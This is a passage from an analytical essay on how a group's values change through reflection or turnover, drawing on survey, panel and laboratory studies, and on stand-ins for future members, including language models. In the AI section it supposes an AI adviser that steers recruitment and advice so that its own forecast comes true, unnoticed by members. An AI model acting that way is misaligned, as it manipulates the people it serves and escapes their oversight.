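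Feng and Ke call their planner "strongly non-dictatorial" because everyone has some weight. But when the future is endless, the planner uses a discounted sum, which Chichilnisky would call a dictatorship of the present. Both descriptions can hold because every later generation can influence the ranking of some pair of futures, but once the planner clearly prefers one future to another, sufficiently distant generations can't reverse that preference. This is fair if it is enough for each person to have some weight, but not if the distant future as a whole should be able to reverse the planner's preference.

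### What a real group could give up

Packel thought his impossibility result was more conceptual than practical, because real groups seldom choose by a rule designed in advance for every possible set of preferences. A cooperative that knows roughly what its members might want doesn't need such a rule. Feng and Ke's positive result also depends on restricting the possible preferences, by assuming that everyone discounts the future in a fairly regular way.

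Stationarity is also optional. A group can keep to its plans without it by using Millner and Heal's shifting weights, provided the group accepts that its starting date will have a lasting influence.

If a group drops Arrow's restriction to rankings and can compare how strongly different people prefer one future to another, it can add up those strengths without making anyone a dictator. This works well for decisions about water or flood defences, where harms and benefits are fairly easy to compare. It is much less reliable for a dispute about whether wild land matters in its own right, because there is no agreed way to measure one person's reverence against another's indifference.

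A finite horizon is the easiest assumption to accept, since every real group will end. If the last date is known, a group can weight all generations equally and add up their welfare, so that any gain to anyone raises the total. With endless generations, the totals of two very different futures may both be infinite. A last date doesn't remove Arrow's original problem, though, because his theorem was already about finite groups. The group still needs measures of welfare that can be added together.

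Few groups know when they will end, so they might weight each future generation by its chance of existing. These weights fall over time, as they do under discounting, but they are easier to defend because later people count fully if they exist. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its expected future would be 1,000 years long. A policy that doubled the risk would cut this to 500. That would be a loss to the people who might have lived in those centuries only if existing can be better than not existing. A vote can't settle that question, because the answer determines who has a vote.

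## Whether values change by reflection or by the replacement of members

If today's members would come to agree with future members on reflection, it would matter less whether anyone can count those future members. They might come to agree if values change mostly because people learn and think, as in the cooperative whose members changed their minds, but they might not if values change mainly because newcomers replace those who leave, as in the cooperative whose founders lost their majority. Sociologists have tried to measure where real populations fall between these two cases.

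### Splitting a change in two

In a hypothetical cooperative, values change both by reflection and by the replacement of members. It starts with 60 conservers and 40 developers. After ten years, 50 founders have left, 30 of them conservers, and 50 newcomers have arrived, 15 of them conservers. Five of the conservers who stayed have changed their minds and become developers. The share of conservers has fallen by 20 percentage points, to 40%.

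Support for conserving fell from 60% to 50% among the members who stayed, and they hold half the places. The other half passed from people who were 60% conservers to people who are 30% conservers. The change is therefore

0.5 × (50 − 60) + 0.5 × (30 − 60) = −5 − 15 = −20,

so changed minds account for a quarter of the fall and replacement for three-quarters.

This calculation requires knowing who stayed. Most long-running national surveys use a new sample each time, so researchers compare birth cohorts, groups of people born at about the same time. Suppose support for a policy rises by 0.5 points a year among people born in any given year, and in any given survey is 0.4 points higher for each later year of birth. Over 20 years, change within cohorts adds 10 points. If the average adult's year of birth moves forward by 15 years in that time, replacement adds 15 × 0.4 = 6 points.

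Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, apply this method to the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. In 1973, 11.8% of respondents said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were not wrong at all. By 2018, 58.3% did. Over the whole period, change within cohorts contributed about 27 points and replacement about 17, or 58% and 37% of the total. (The straight-line method leaves the rest unexplained.) Separate estimates for shorter periods look very different from one another:

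| Period | Change within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Until 1991, new generations of Americans were more accepting than the old ones they replaced, but each generation became slightly less accepting over time, and the two trends nearly cancelled out. After 1991, the same people became much more accepting, although extrapolating from how they had been changing would have predicted the opposite. The trend among newcomers predicted how existing members would change better than those members' own recent past did.

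Each half of the split combines several influences. Change within cohorts reflects both aging and events that everyone lived through. Replacement brings in people who differ in many ways at once. When Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, their estimate of replacement's effect over the whole period fell by 46%.

Attitudes to same-sex relationships are also unusual in how they changed. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities in the same survey between 1972 and 2018. Differences between cohorts outweighed changes within them for 195 of the 283 (69%), but the two were equal for approval of gay marriage.

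### Following the same people

A panel survey returns to the same people, so it can detect changed minds more directly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use panels to compare two accounts of how a person answers a survey question. On the "active updating" account, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it in the light of whatever has happened since, and the adjustment lasts:

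answer now = last answer + new influences.

On the "settled dispositions" account, a person has a fixed tendency that formed before the survey began, and new influences cause only temporary departures from it:

answer now = fixed tendency + passing influences.

Suppose a woman supports a policy in 2006 and opposes it in 2008. If she has changed her mind, she will probably still oppose it in 2010. But if her 2008 answer reflected a passing mood or a misread question, her 2006 answer predicts her 2010 answer just as well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore tested whether people's second answers predicted their third answers better than their first answers did.

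They applied the test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same people three times over four years, in panels running from 2006 to 2014. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the questions, about 40%, and very little on most of the others. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 switched between the first and second surveys. If every switch had been temporary, about 129 of these people would have given their new answer again by chance. But 147 did, which suggests that about 18 people, fewer than 1% of the sample, had changed their minds for good. Yet this question showed more lasting change than at least three-quarters of those tested.

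The clearest exceptions involving values were six questions about gay rights, all of which showed lasting change. On some other topics, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change. This fits the idea that people form many of their views early in life and then keep them.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the exercise with a method that uses all three answers. They analysed each panel separately, giving 536 data sets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, favoured updating in every panel. None was about gay rights, so even the best-known exception depends partly on the method and the years studied.

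But slow change would be hard to detect in a small panel over four years. Between 2002 and 2018, change within cohorts raised acceptance of same-sex relationships by about 1.3 points a year, which adds up to about 21 points over the whole period.

Studies of longer panels find more change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panels and a model that allowed each person's views to move steadily in one direction. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best for 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, so fifty years of movement in the same direction would add up to only about a third of a standard deviation.

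Edelmann and colleagues think researchers should measure how much adults change rather than ask whether they do. Using 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, they set aside random fluctuation and divided the remaining variation into lasting differences between people and change within people during the survey. Change within people made up 9.4% of that variation for the median question and at most 26% for any question. It was largest for topics such as life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders, and very small for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. Answers in the first group are largely reactions to circumstances, while the second group is closer to what most people mean by values.

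*The malleability of cultural values*, however, combines panel data with repeated surveys and argues that individuals in Western societies change their values substantially.

Panels can also miss a shift that moves everybody the same distance. Kiley and Vaisey point out that such a shift drops out of their test, because the test uses only people's positions relative to one another. This may have happened with marijuana. They found little lasting change of mind about legalising it and concluded that new generations had driven most of the trend, but Hout found that changes within cohorts mattered about as much as differences between them. If everyone were learning the same thing, one would expect a common shift, so the test is weakest where reflection might matter most. Vaisey and Kiley's later results reduce this worry somewhat, because a model with neither individual updating nor any movement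 in the average fitted 83% of their data sets acceptably.

Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data to Understand Individual Belief Change*, add that an average change reveals little about individuals. It is the product of the share who changed, the typical size of their change and how one-sided its direction was. An average rise of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved up by 10, that a tenth of the population moved from the bottom to the top, or that 30% did so while 20% went the opposite way. Using simulations, Keskintürk and colleagues found that researchers can narrow down the possibilities but can seldom tell which people changed. An extrapolation has to model particular people, so it needs information about individuals that panels rarely provide.

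### Why survey change is not reflection

Even if adults rarely change their values, today's members might still reach their successors' views on reflection. Surveys don't measure what people would think after a year of reflection with access to every relevant fact. Someone who gives the same answer in 2006 and 2010 may not have met a reason to reconsider. Vaisey and Kiley accept that settled views can change permanently when circumstances change, but they think such circumstances are rare and mostly confined to major public events. Extrapolation would give people far more new information than most meet in a lifetime.

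People can also change their minds without reflecting. Kiley and Vaisey expected to find changes in people's views on gay rights because Barack Obama and other political leaders had changed their positions during those years. A voter who follows a party leader may have learned something from the leader's reasons, or may just be loyal.

A poll from March 2013 gives better evidence about why people changed. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) reports that 57% of Americans said society should accept homosexuality, up from 47% ten years earlier. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* recounts that the pollsters asked people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage why they had done so. About a third said they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. Both answers resemble what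 extrapolation is supposed to add, although people are not always good judges of what persuaded them.

Even so, a generation can change in the same direction as its successors without coming to agree with them. Between 2003 and 2013, support for same-sex marriage rose from 17% to 31% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980, so the gap between them grew from 34 points to 39. To reach the younger generation's view, an extrapolation of the older generation's values would have had to change them much more than those ten years did. Whether it would have done so may depend on why the generations differed. If the main reason was that younger people had more openly gay friends, giving older people similar experience might close most of the gap. More information might do much less if the difference came from habits and loyalties formed in childhood.

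Ageing can also change values without improving them. *How Your Personal Values Change as You Age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research which found that values shift in predictable ways over a lifetime, with young people tending to care more about excitement. When Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as including fifty years of growing up, he means growing wiser, but a realistic model of a person fifty years older would also have less taste for excitement. Nobody has shown that this makes the older self a better judge. If the extrapolation keeps every effect of age, it will make a young group's values more like those of old people. To avoid that, someone has to separate maturity from the other effects of ageing, and survey data can't be used to do this.

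Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a college degree and found that, for more than 80% of 183 questions, people changing their minds played a smaller part in opinion change among graduates. They suggest that college makes people's views more settled. Graduates may have changed their views earlier, or people who go to college may have firmer opinions to begin with. Either way, members who know more may not keep changing their views until they agree with their successors.

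New members' values may be no better informed than those of the members they replace, since new members grow up with mistakes and fashions of their own. Hout found that Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s gave more liberal answers than those born before 1930 on 60% of the questions, and more conservative ones on only 5%. A liberal may see this as progress and a conservative as decline, and the surveys can't show who is right.

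On some divisive questions, neither reflection nor replacement changes opinion much. Abortion ranked 237th out of Hout's 283 topics for the amount of change, despite half a century of argument and the replacement of most of the adult population. On such a question, choosing today's members or those thirty years from now might make little difference, because the two groups would be divided in much the same way.

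Most of this evidence comes from whole countries, which people enter mostly by birth. Clubs and firms replace members much faster, so turnover has more chance to change their values. People also choose to join and leave them, often because of what the group stands for. The developers in the cooperative might leave because they keep losing votes, and the remaining members would then favour conserving more on average, though nobody had changed their mind.

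### Norms that outlive the people who started them

So far we have assumed that newcomers arrive with fixed values. In real groups, they also learn values from existing members, and if they learn enough, the group's values can outlast everyone who first held them.

In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961), the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group's shared judgement survives the replacement of its members. They used an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who watched it alone estimated the movement at about 4 inches. In small groups, Jacobs and Campbell planted assistants who claimed to see 15 or 16 inches, and the real participants raised their own estimates sharply. After each round of 30 judgements, a newcomer replaced one member. The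 assistants left first, then the participants who had heard them. Traces of the inflated estimate lasted for four or five generations after the last assistant had gone, but the estimates kept falling until they roughly matched those of people watching alone.

A simple model explains the decay. Suppose, for simplicity, that each generation replaces the whole group, and that newcomers end up four-fifths of the way from their own perception to the group's estimate. If the group begins 12 inches too high, then after *n* generations the remaining error is

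12 × 0.8ⁿ inches,

which is 3.9 inches after five generations and 1.3 after ten. If newcomers went 99% of the way instead, 90% of the original error would remain after ten generations. How long a norm lasts therefore depends on how strongly newcomers' own experience pulls against it.

Later experiments support this. In *Norm Change over Subject Generations as a Function of Arbitrariness of Prescribed Norms* (1976), Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif used the same illusion and found that groups abandoned more arbitrary norms faster. In *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture* (1971), Karl Weick and David Gilfillan had groups play a game in which members could not talk and had to choose numbers that added up to a target. They taught some groups an easy strategy and others a harder one that worked equally well. New members kept the easy strategy but soon dropped the harder one.

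Even moderate learning of this kind could reverse the result in the cooperative. On reflection, 70% of its newcomers would develop the land, so after twenty years the developers lead by 70 to 30. If a third of the developers who join came to love the open land because they work beside people who do, the newcomers would instead favour conserving it by about 53 to 47, and the founders' view would still prevail after all the founders had left.

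Founders of firms seem to have a similar lasting influence. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology companies in California and found that the founders' ideas about managing employees helped predict how many managers and administrators a company had later, even when someone else was running it. A company's early choices about hiring and procedures can keep the founders' approach going without anyone having to believe in it.

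In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that companies which changed their founders' approach lost more employees, especially long-serving ones. A change in an institution's values can therefore cause turnover as well as result from it. Outsiders may think new staff brought the new values when the values changed before the old staff left.

### Is an inherited habit a value?

Persistence alone doesn't show that an institution has its own values. Defenders of that view might welcome these results, since the groups kept something that no longer depended on any founding member. But the groups in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment were passing on a mistake about a light, and if anyone had told them it wasn't moving, they would have had no reason to defend the larger estimate. Extrapolation corrects factual mistakes, so it would remove this tradition at the first step.

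The strategies in Weick and Gilfillan's game are different. Members who learned that theirs was arbitrary could still have good reason to keep it, because they needed a shared strategy and already had one. The same is true of driving on the left. But such a group values coordination, and it would lose nothing important if everyone switched to an equally good rule at the same time.

An inherited practice has a better claim to be one of the group's values if members would still support it after learning how it began and what the alternatives were, and would regret replacing it with something equally convenient. Suppose the cooperative holds a silent walk around its land each spring. The founders began it to keep warm because their first meeting hall had no roof. Members who learn this might keep the walk because it has become their way of honouring the place, in which case they have turned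 an accidental habit into a value.

This test relies on what current members would say, so it does not show that the institution values anything independently of them. A stronger case that the institution itself holds a value requires more than imitation, because copying can preserve a practice in a group with no purposes at all, just as it preserves an accent in a town. The practice would have to serve a purpose in the charter, or shape decisions that members defend by appealing to it, as in Pettit's account of groups that make commitments and answer for them.

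Socialisation also complicates the choice between present and future members. If newcomers largely adopt the group's existing values, today's members are a better guide to later members' values than the surveys suggest. But later members will agree with the founders partly because the founders' group shaped their values, so their agreement is weak evidence that the founders were right, just as three people who copied the same answer provide little more evidence than one.

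### A moving target for AI

Some AI researchers have tried to build systems that can follow values as they change. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues worry that AI trained on today's values could entrench today's moral mistakes, as a system trained in an age of slavery might have entrenched slavery. They trained 18 language models on text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, so that each would reflect the outlook of its period.

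These models stand in for the people of each century in tests of other AI systems. In one test, a system has to keep up with values as they change. In another, it has to predict how values will change before it sees the evidence. A further test adds feedback, so the system also influences the people whose values it is following. Qiu and colleagues tried methods that keep updating on the latest preferences and methods that project the trend forward.

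These models span nine centuries, so almost all the change between them comes from one population replacing another. A system that learned to predict the nineteenth century's values from those of earlier centuries would have learned what later generations came to believe. It might be useless for working out what a medieval farmer would have thought after more reflection. Very few medieval farmers left any writing to learn from. The models also reflect every kind of change, and someone still has to decide which changes were progress.

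Qiu and a different group of co-authors later studied the risk of feedback in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They argue that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write, which could harden existing opinions. They simulated this loop and, in records of real conversations with ChatGPT, found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after the release of new versions. Those drops fit the hypothesis, but changes in who used ChatGPT or what they used it for might also explain them.

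Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, treats changing values as a separate obstacle to aligning AI with what people want. Even if developers decided whose values or which goals an AI should serve, and found out what people want, the answer could change afterwards. Großmann calls this the "dynamic" problem and points to views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that have shifted within a few decades. AI can make the problem worse by changing the values by which people later judge it. For example, if people who talk to AI systems every day become more willing to let AI act for them, the systems will seem better aligned without having improved.

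A collective's average values can change because its members change their minds or because its membership changes, and these call for different responses. An AI that serves the cooperative should normally follow its members when they learn something and revise their views, as a good adviser would. When the average moves because people have joined or left, following it means deciding that the newcomers now count and that those who left no longer do. An AI that tracks the latest average makes that decision without anyone having considered it.

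The distinction matters more if the AI can influence both processes. Suppose the cooperative uses an AI system to advertise for members and to advise them once they join. If the system forecasts that the group will favour building, it might attract people who like building and stress the case for houses, which would make its forecast come true. Checking its advice against current opinion would not reveal this influence. To detect it, the cooperative would have to record who joined and why, and compare the views of members who rely on the system with those of members who don't.

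One reply to Großmann is that AI should follow principles that people with different values reach by a fair process, so that nobody has to treat one set of values as final. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set, but objects that it only shifts the problem to deciding what makes the process fair. If the group's members change, that includes deciding who takes part each time the group repeats the process.

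## How well stand-ins can speak for members who are absent

The cooperative's founders can't ask the people who will join in ten years what they want. To count those people's values now, the founders need a stand-in, which is a person, office or model that represents absent members. A stand-in might know the newcomers' interests, such as their need for clean water from the spring. It might correctly guess the opinions they will hold when they arrive. Or it might work out what they would want after long reflection, which could differ from those opinions. Extrapolation requires knowing these reflective values, but most experiments on stand-ins test only whether present people will protect later people's interests.

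### Representatives nobody can dismiss

People who don't exist yet can't appoint a representative or, as Tännsjö objected, hold one to account. In *Representing the Future*, Santos Campos (2020) considers weaker tests, such as whether a representative's claims match the interests later people turn out to have. He thinks even a match would not amount to representation. Representatives have duties to the people they speak for, but here they would have to invent those people first, and could then claim almost anything on their behalf.

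Santos Campos also doubts that resembling future people is enough to represent them. A school council may include teachers, parents and pupils without representing the school itself. Likewise, young adults resemble future people in some ways, but that doesn't make them representatives of future people. He also cites evidence that young adults take more risks than older adults and think more in terms of urgency, so they may not be especially far-sighted.

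He himself proposes that governments should represent children, whether or not children vote. Laws already apply to children, and they share long-term interests with children not yet born. This gives a stand-in real people to answer to, and it works well for interests such as a stable climate. But today's children may not share the values of children born in 2060, even if they share that interest.

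Proposals to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations differ over who should elect them. Under one plan, members of environmental groups would vote for them. Under another, every citizen would have a second vote for special representatives, who could delay laws. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, objects that the number of seats would be arbitrary. The first plan also gives environmentalists more votes than anyone else, and the second requires the government to decide which parties truly care about the future. Under both plans, only people alive today could vote these representatives out.

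### Trustees of the power to decide

Thompson accepts that future citizens can't have representatives in the normal sense, and proposes that present people act as trustees of the democratic process. The trustees would protect later people's "competent control" over their own decisions, rather than promote everything those people might need or want. Competent control means that a later majority can form a settled, informed judgement and act on it. In a modest version of the principle, adapted from John Locke's rule about taking land from the commons, each generation should leave its successors "enough and as good" control as it has itself. In a more demanding version, it should leave them as much control as it can without losing control of its own affairs.

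Thompson argues that because nobody knows what distant generations will want, we should make sure they can decide for themselves. People often argue instead that this ignorance means those generations should count for little. Trustees can protect that ability to decide without knowing who will be born, so they avoid the non-identity problem.

Thompson partly models trustees for later citizens on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the common people. Such trustees might make a government justify any damage to later citizens' control, or halt a law while a court reviewed it. The trustees could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens, and Thompson thinks an assembly would have more legitimacy. British Columbia chose such an assembly more or less at random to consider changing its electoral system. The members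 met for nine months, and Thompson reports that nearly all of them became remarkably competent in the subject. The task suited trusteeship because it concerned the way later voters would make decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

In the cooperative, trustees would oppose a rule requiring a unanimous vote to lift a ban on building. But Thompson suggests that their challenges might be limited to political procedures. The founders could then sell all the land without changing the voting rules, leaving newcomers with full control of the cooperative but little to decide. If the trustees may protect the land too, they have to judge which resources later members will need to make worthwhile choices. This is a judgement about interests, but a much narrower one than guessing what newcomers will want to do with the land.

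Trustees can't supply absent members' values for an extrapolation, because they deliberately avoid guessing them. But trusteeship does limit how anyone may use the result. A trustee would object to letting a single extrapolation settle the use of the land for ever, even if it was accurate, because later members could no longer decide for themselves.

### When later groups inherit what is left

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game to test whether people will leave anything for successors who can't repay them. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

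When people chose individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of ten units. Yet only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a full pool. Two pools survived to the third group and none to the fourth. In another version, all five people voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

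A simple calculation shows why the rule made such a difference. Suppose that cooperators take exactly 10 units and everyone else takes 20. If people choose individually, the pool survives only when all five cooperate. With 68% cooperators and random groups, the chance of this is

0.68⁵ ≈ 15%.

Under the median rule, three cooperators are enough, and the chance rises to 81%. Voting also assured people that nobody could exploit their restraint. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, which would bring the chance to almost 99%.

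The vote had to bind everyone, however. In another version, it bound only three of the five people, and the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate longer games. After 15 groups, 84% of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three people.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the experiment online with a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups renewed the pool 16.7% of the time without voting and 87.5% with it. When participants knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1% and 84.6%.

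Balmford and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement came from the rule itself. They took the choices people had made without a vote, formed new groups at random in a simulation and applied the median rule. When the limit was known, this raised the renewal rate only from 19% to 33%, whereas the choices of people who actually voted gave a rate of 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently when they knew the vote would bind everyone.

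Nobody in these games spoke for the later groups. Most participants already wanted to leave something for those groups, whose interests were obvious because they would earn more from a full pool than from an empty one. The results support relying on today's members when most of them are generous and later members' interests are clear, but they are much less useful in a dispute about values.

### Giving one person the job

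Future Design, a research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo started in Japan, asks people to speak for an imaginary future generation. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea with students in groups of three, arranged in chains. The first group in each chain chose between sharing 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If it took the smaller sum, the options stayed the same.

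In some chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, although that member's pay still came from the present group's earnings. Groups with such a stand-in chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

The stand-ins seem to have persuaded other members of their groups, 54% of whom ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a stand-in. A questionnaire measured how much each participant cared about other people's outcomes. In groups where all three members were "prosocial" by this measure, the stand-in made little difference. Among the remaining groups, the sustainable option won in 13 of the 21 with a stand-in and in none of the 9 without.

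These results warrant caution because the 60 groups' decisions were not independent. The groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted.

The effect was much weaker in Bangladesh. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran a similar game with 504 people in the capital city of Dhaka and in farming villages. In Dhaka, the stand-in made almost no difference. In the villages, most groups chose the sustainable option anyway, which left little room for improvement. Across both places, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

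*Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020) reports a version of the game in which Japanese students voted without discussion. Some students had an extra vote to cast on behalf of later groups, but they used it for the sustainable option only about half the time.

| Experiment | Stand-in | Sustainable choices without | Sustainable choices with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamijo and colleagues, Japan | One of three negotiates for later groups | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
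| Shahrier and colleagues, Dhaka | One of three speaks for later groups | 12 of 42 (29%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Shahrier and colleagues, villages | One of three speaks for later groups | 31 of 42 (74%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |
| *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, Japan | One of three has an extra vote | 9% | 15% |
| The same experiment | All three have an extra vote | 9% | 17% |

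(The percentages for the voting experiment come from a simulation that combined the participants' votes into groups in many different ways.)

Voting worked much better in Hauser's game than in the yen game because most people in Hauser's game wanted to preserve the pool, and taking too much would destroy it. In the yen game, most voters preferred the larger payment, which cost the next group only 900 yen. Voting therefore protects later people only if the majority already wants to protect them.

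Giving one voter an extra vote to cast for a future generation can make other voters less generous toward that generation. Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), in *Hearing the voice of future generations*, tested this with a version of Demeny voting, which is usually meant to give parents extra votes for their children. Half of the people who had voted for the future under ordinary voting switched sides when somebody else held the extra vote. They may have felt that the future was now someone else's responsibility.

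In other studies, everyone is asked to imagine being a future person. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, one person represented each generation in the game. Before making their real choice, some players imagined themselves in the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* that this made a sustainable choice 15.8% more likely.

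Kuo and colleagues surveyed people in Taiwan and received 950 valid responses. Half of the respondents answered five open questions about life in the future before they compared climate policies, which made them 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax. However, choosing the tax in a survey cost them nothing. Kuo and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Fuchigami, Ikenaga and Kuroda (2025), in *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception*, used the same approach in a large survey about the upkeep of a Japanese municipality's water supply.

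These experiments measure how present people behave, but not how accurately they imagine the absent ones. This hardly matters in the yen game, because the later groups obviously want more money. People who support a carbon tax after imagining the middle of the century have probably also made a safe guess about future people's interests. But a conserver imagining the cooperative's newcomers may well picture more conservers.

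A stand-in's accuracy could also affect how generous people are. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, in which people chose more sustainably if the benefits would go to later members of their own group and more selfishly if they would go to outsiders. The second study defined the groups by nationality, Japanese and Chinese. If the founders regard newcomers who want to build as outsiders, a stand-in who accurately reports the newcomers' views might make the founders less willing to help them. A stand-in who wanted to protect the newcomers would then have a reason to make them sound more like the founders.

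### Offices for future generations

Several countries have given the job of speaking for absent members to a permanent office. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which gave him some power to delay it. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

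Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. His office investigated environmental complaints and could challenge official decisions. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the post became a deputy position under a single ombudsman, with less independent power.

Wales chose a weaker office, which has lasted longer. Under a 2015 law, a Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly but can decline to follow the recommendations. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a planned motorway near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had criticised. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it's hard to tell how much her criticism mattered.

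Thompson thought that trustees were more likely to have too little power than too much. The Israeli and Hungarian offices suggest that the two dangers are connected, because living politicians have a reason to weaken an office strong enough to obstruct them. Future people can't protect a good representative or dismiss a bad one.

International bodies have moved cautiously. Thompson noted that UN member states had always blocked formal proposals for a guardian of future generations. In 2024 they adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. At the end of that year, Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner with intergenerational fairness in his title. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport, and intergenerational fairness includes disputes between young and old people alive now.

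Issues such as a motorway's cost or a polluted river mainly concern people's interests, and an office can do useful work on them without knowing what later people will value. The older offices also offer an unusual chance to test guesses about later people's opinions. Israelis born during Shoham's term are now in their twenties, so researchers could ask them whether they agree with what he said on behalf of future generations. Their answers would show whether he predicted their views, but not what they would think after much more reflection.

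### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can answer questions in the role of someone who will join the cooperative in 2050, and it costs far less than an office. But the model learned from text that already exists, so its account of that person's values is a present-day guess, however convincing it sounds. A thousand answers from the same model are not independent evidence, and whoever writes the instructions can influence the answers by how they describe the imagined person.

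One test would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date and compare its forecasts with later surveys. Qiu's models of past centuries show how someone might build such a test. It would be hard to pass, because a model trained only on text from before 1991, for example, might have little basis for predicting Americans' later acceptance of same-sex relationships.

How accurate a model needs to be depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the cooperative counts its 100 founders and the 50 people who will join over ten years. If a share *d* of the newcomers would develop the land on reflection, the developers number

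40 + 50*d*

out of 150, and the two sides tie when *d* is 70%, which is the true figure in the example. A model that estimated 66% would give the conservers a lead of 77 to 73, while one that estimated 74% would give the developers the same lead. If the cooperative counts 100 newcomers over twenty years, the developers win whenever *d* is above 60%, so errors of a few points don't change the result.

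Reflective values are harder to test because nobody has lived through the ideal reflection the model is supposed to predict. A modest test could use a citizens' assembly. Researchers would record each member's opinions at the start, give the model the same evidence the members will hear, and compare its predictions with what the members think months later. Success would show that the model can predict how a few months of discussion affect living people's opinions, but it would not show that the model can predict what unborn people would think after decades of growing up.

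The cooperative could also correct its stand-in as real newcomers arrive. After four years it will have 20 of them. If 14 would develop the land, that suggests about 70% of later newcomers would too, with a margin of error of about 20 points. This estimate is too rough to settle a close decision, but it could show that a model predicting 30% was wrong. A nation would wait much longer for comparable evidence about people not yet born, and such evidence could not correct a single extrapolation with permanent effects.
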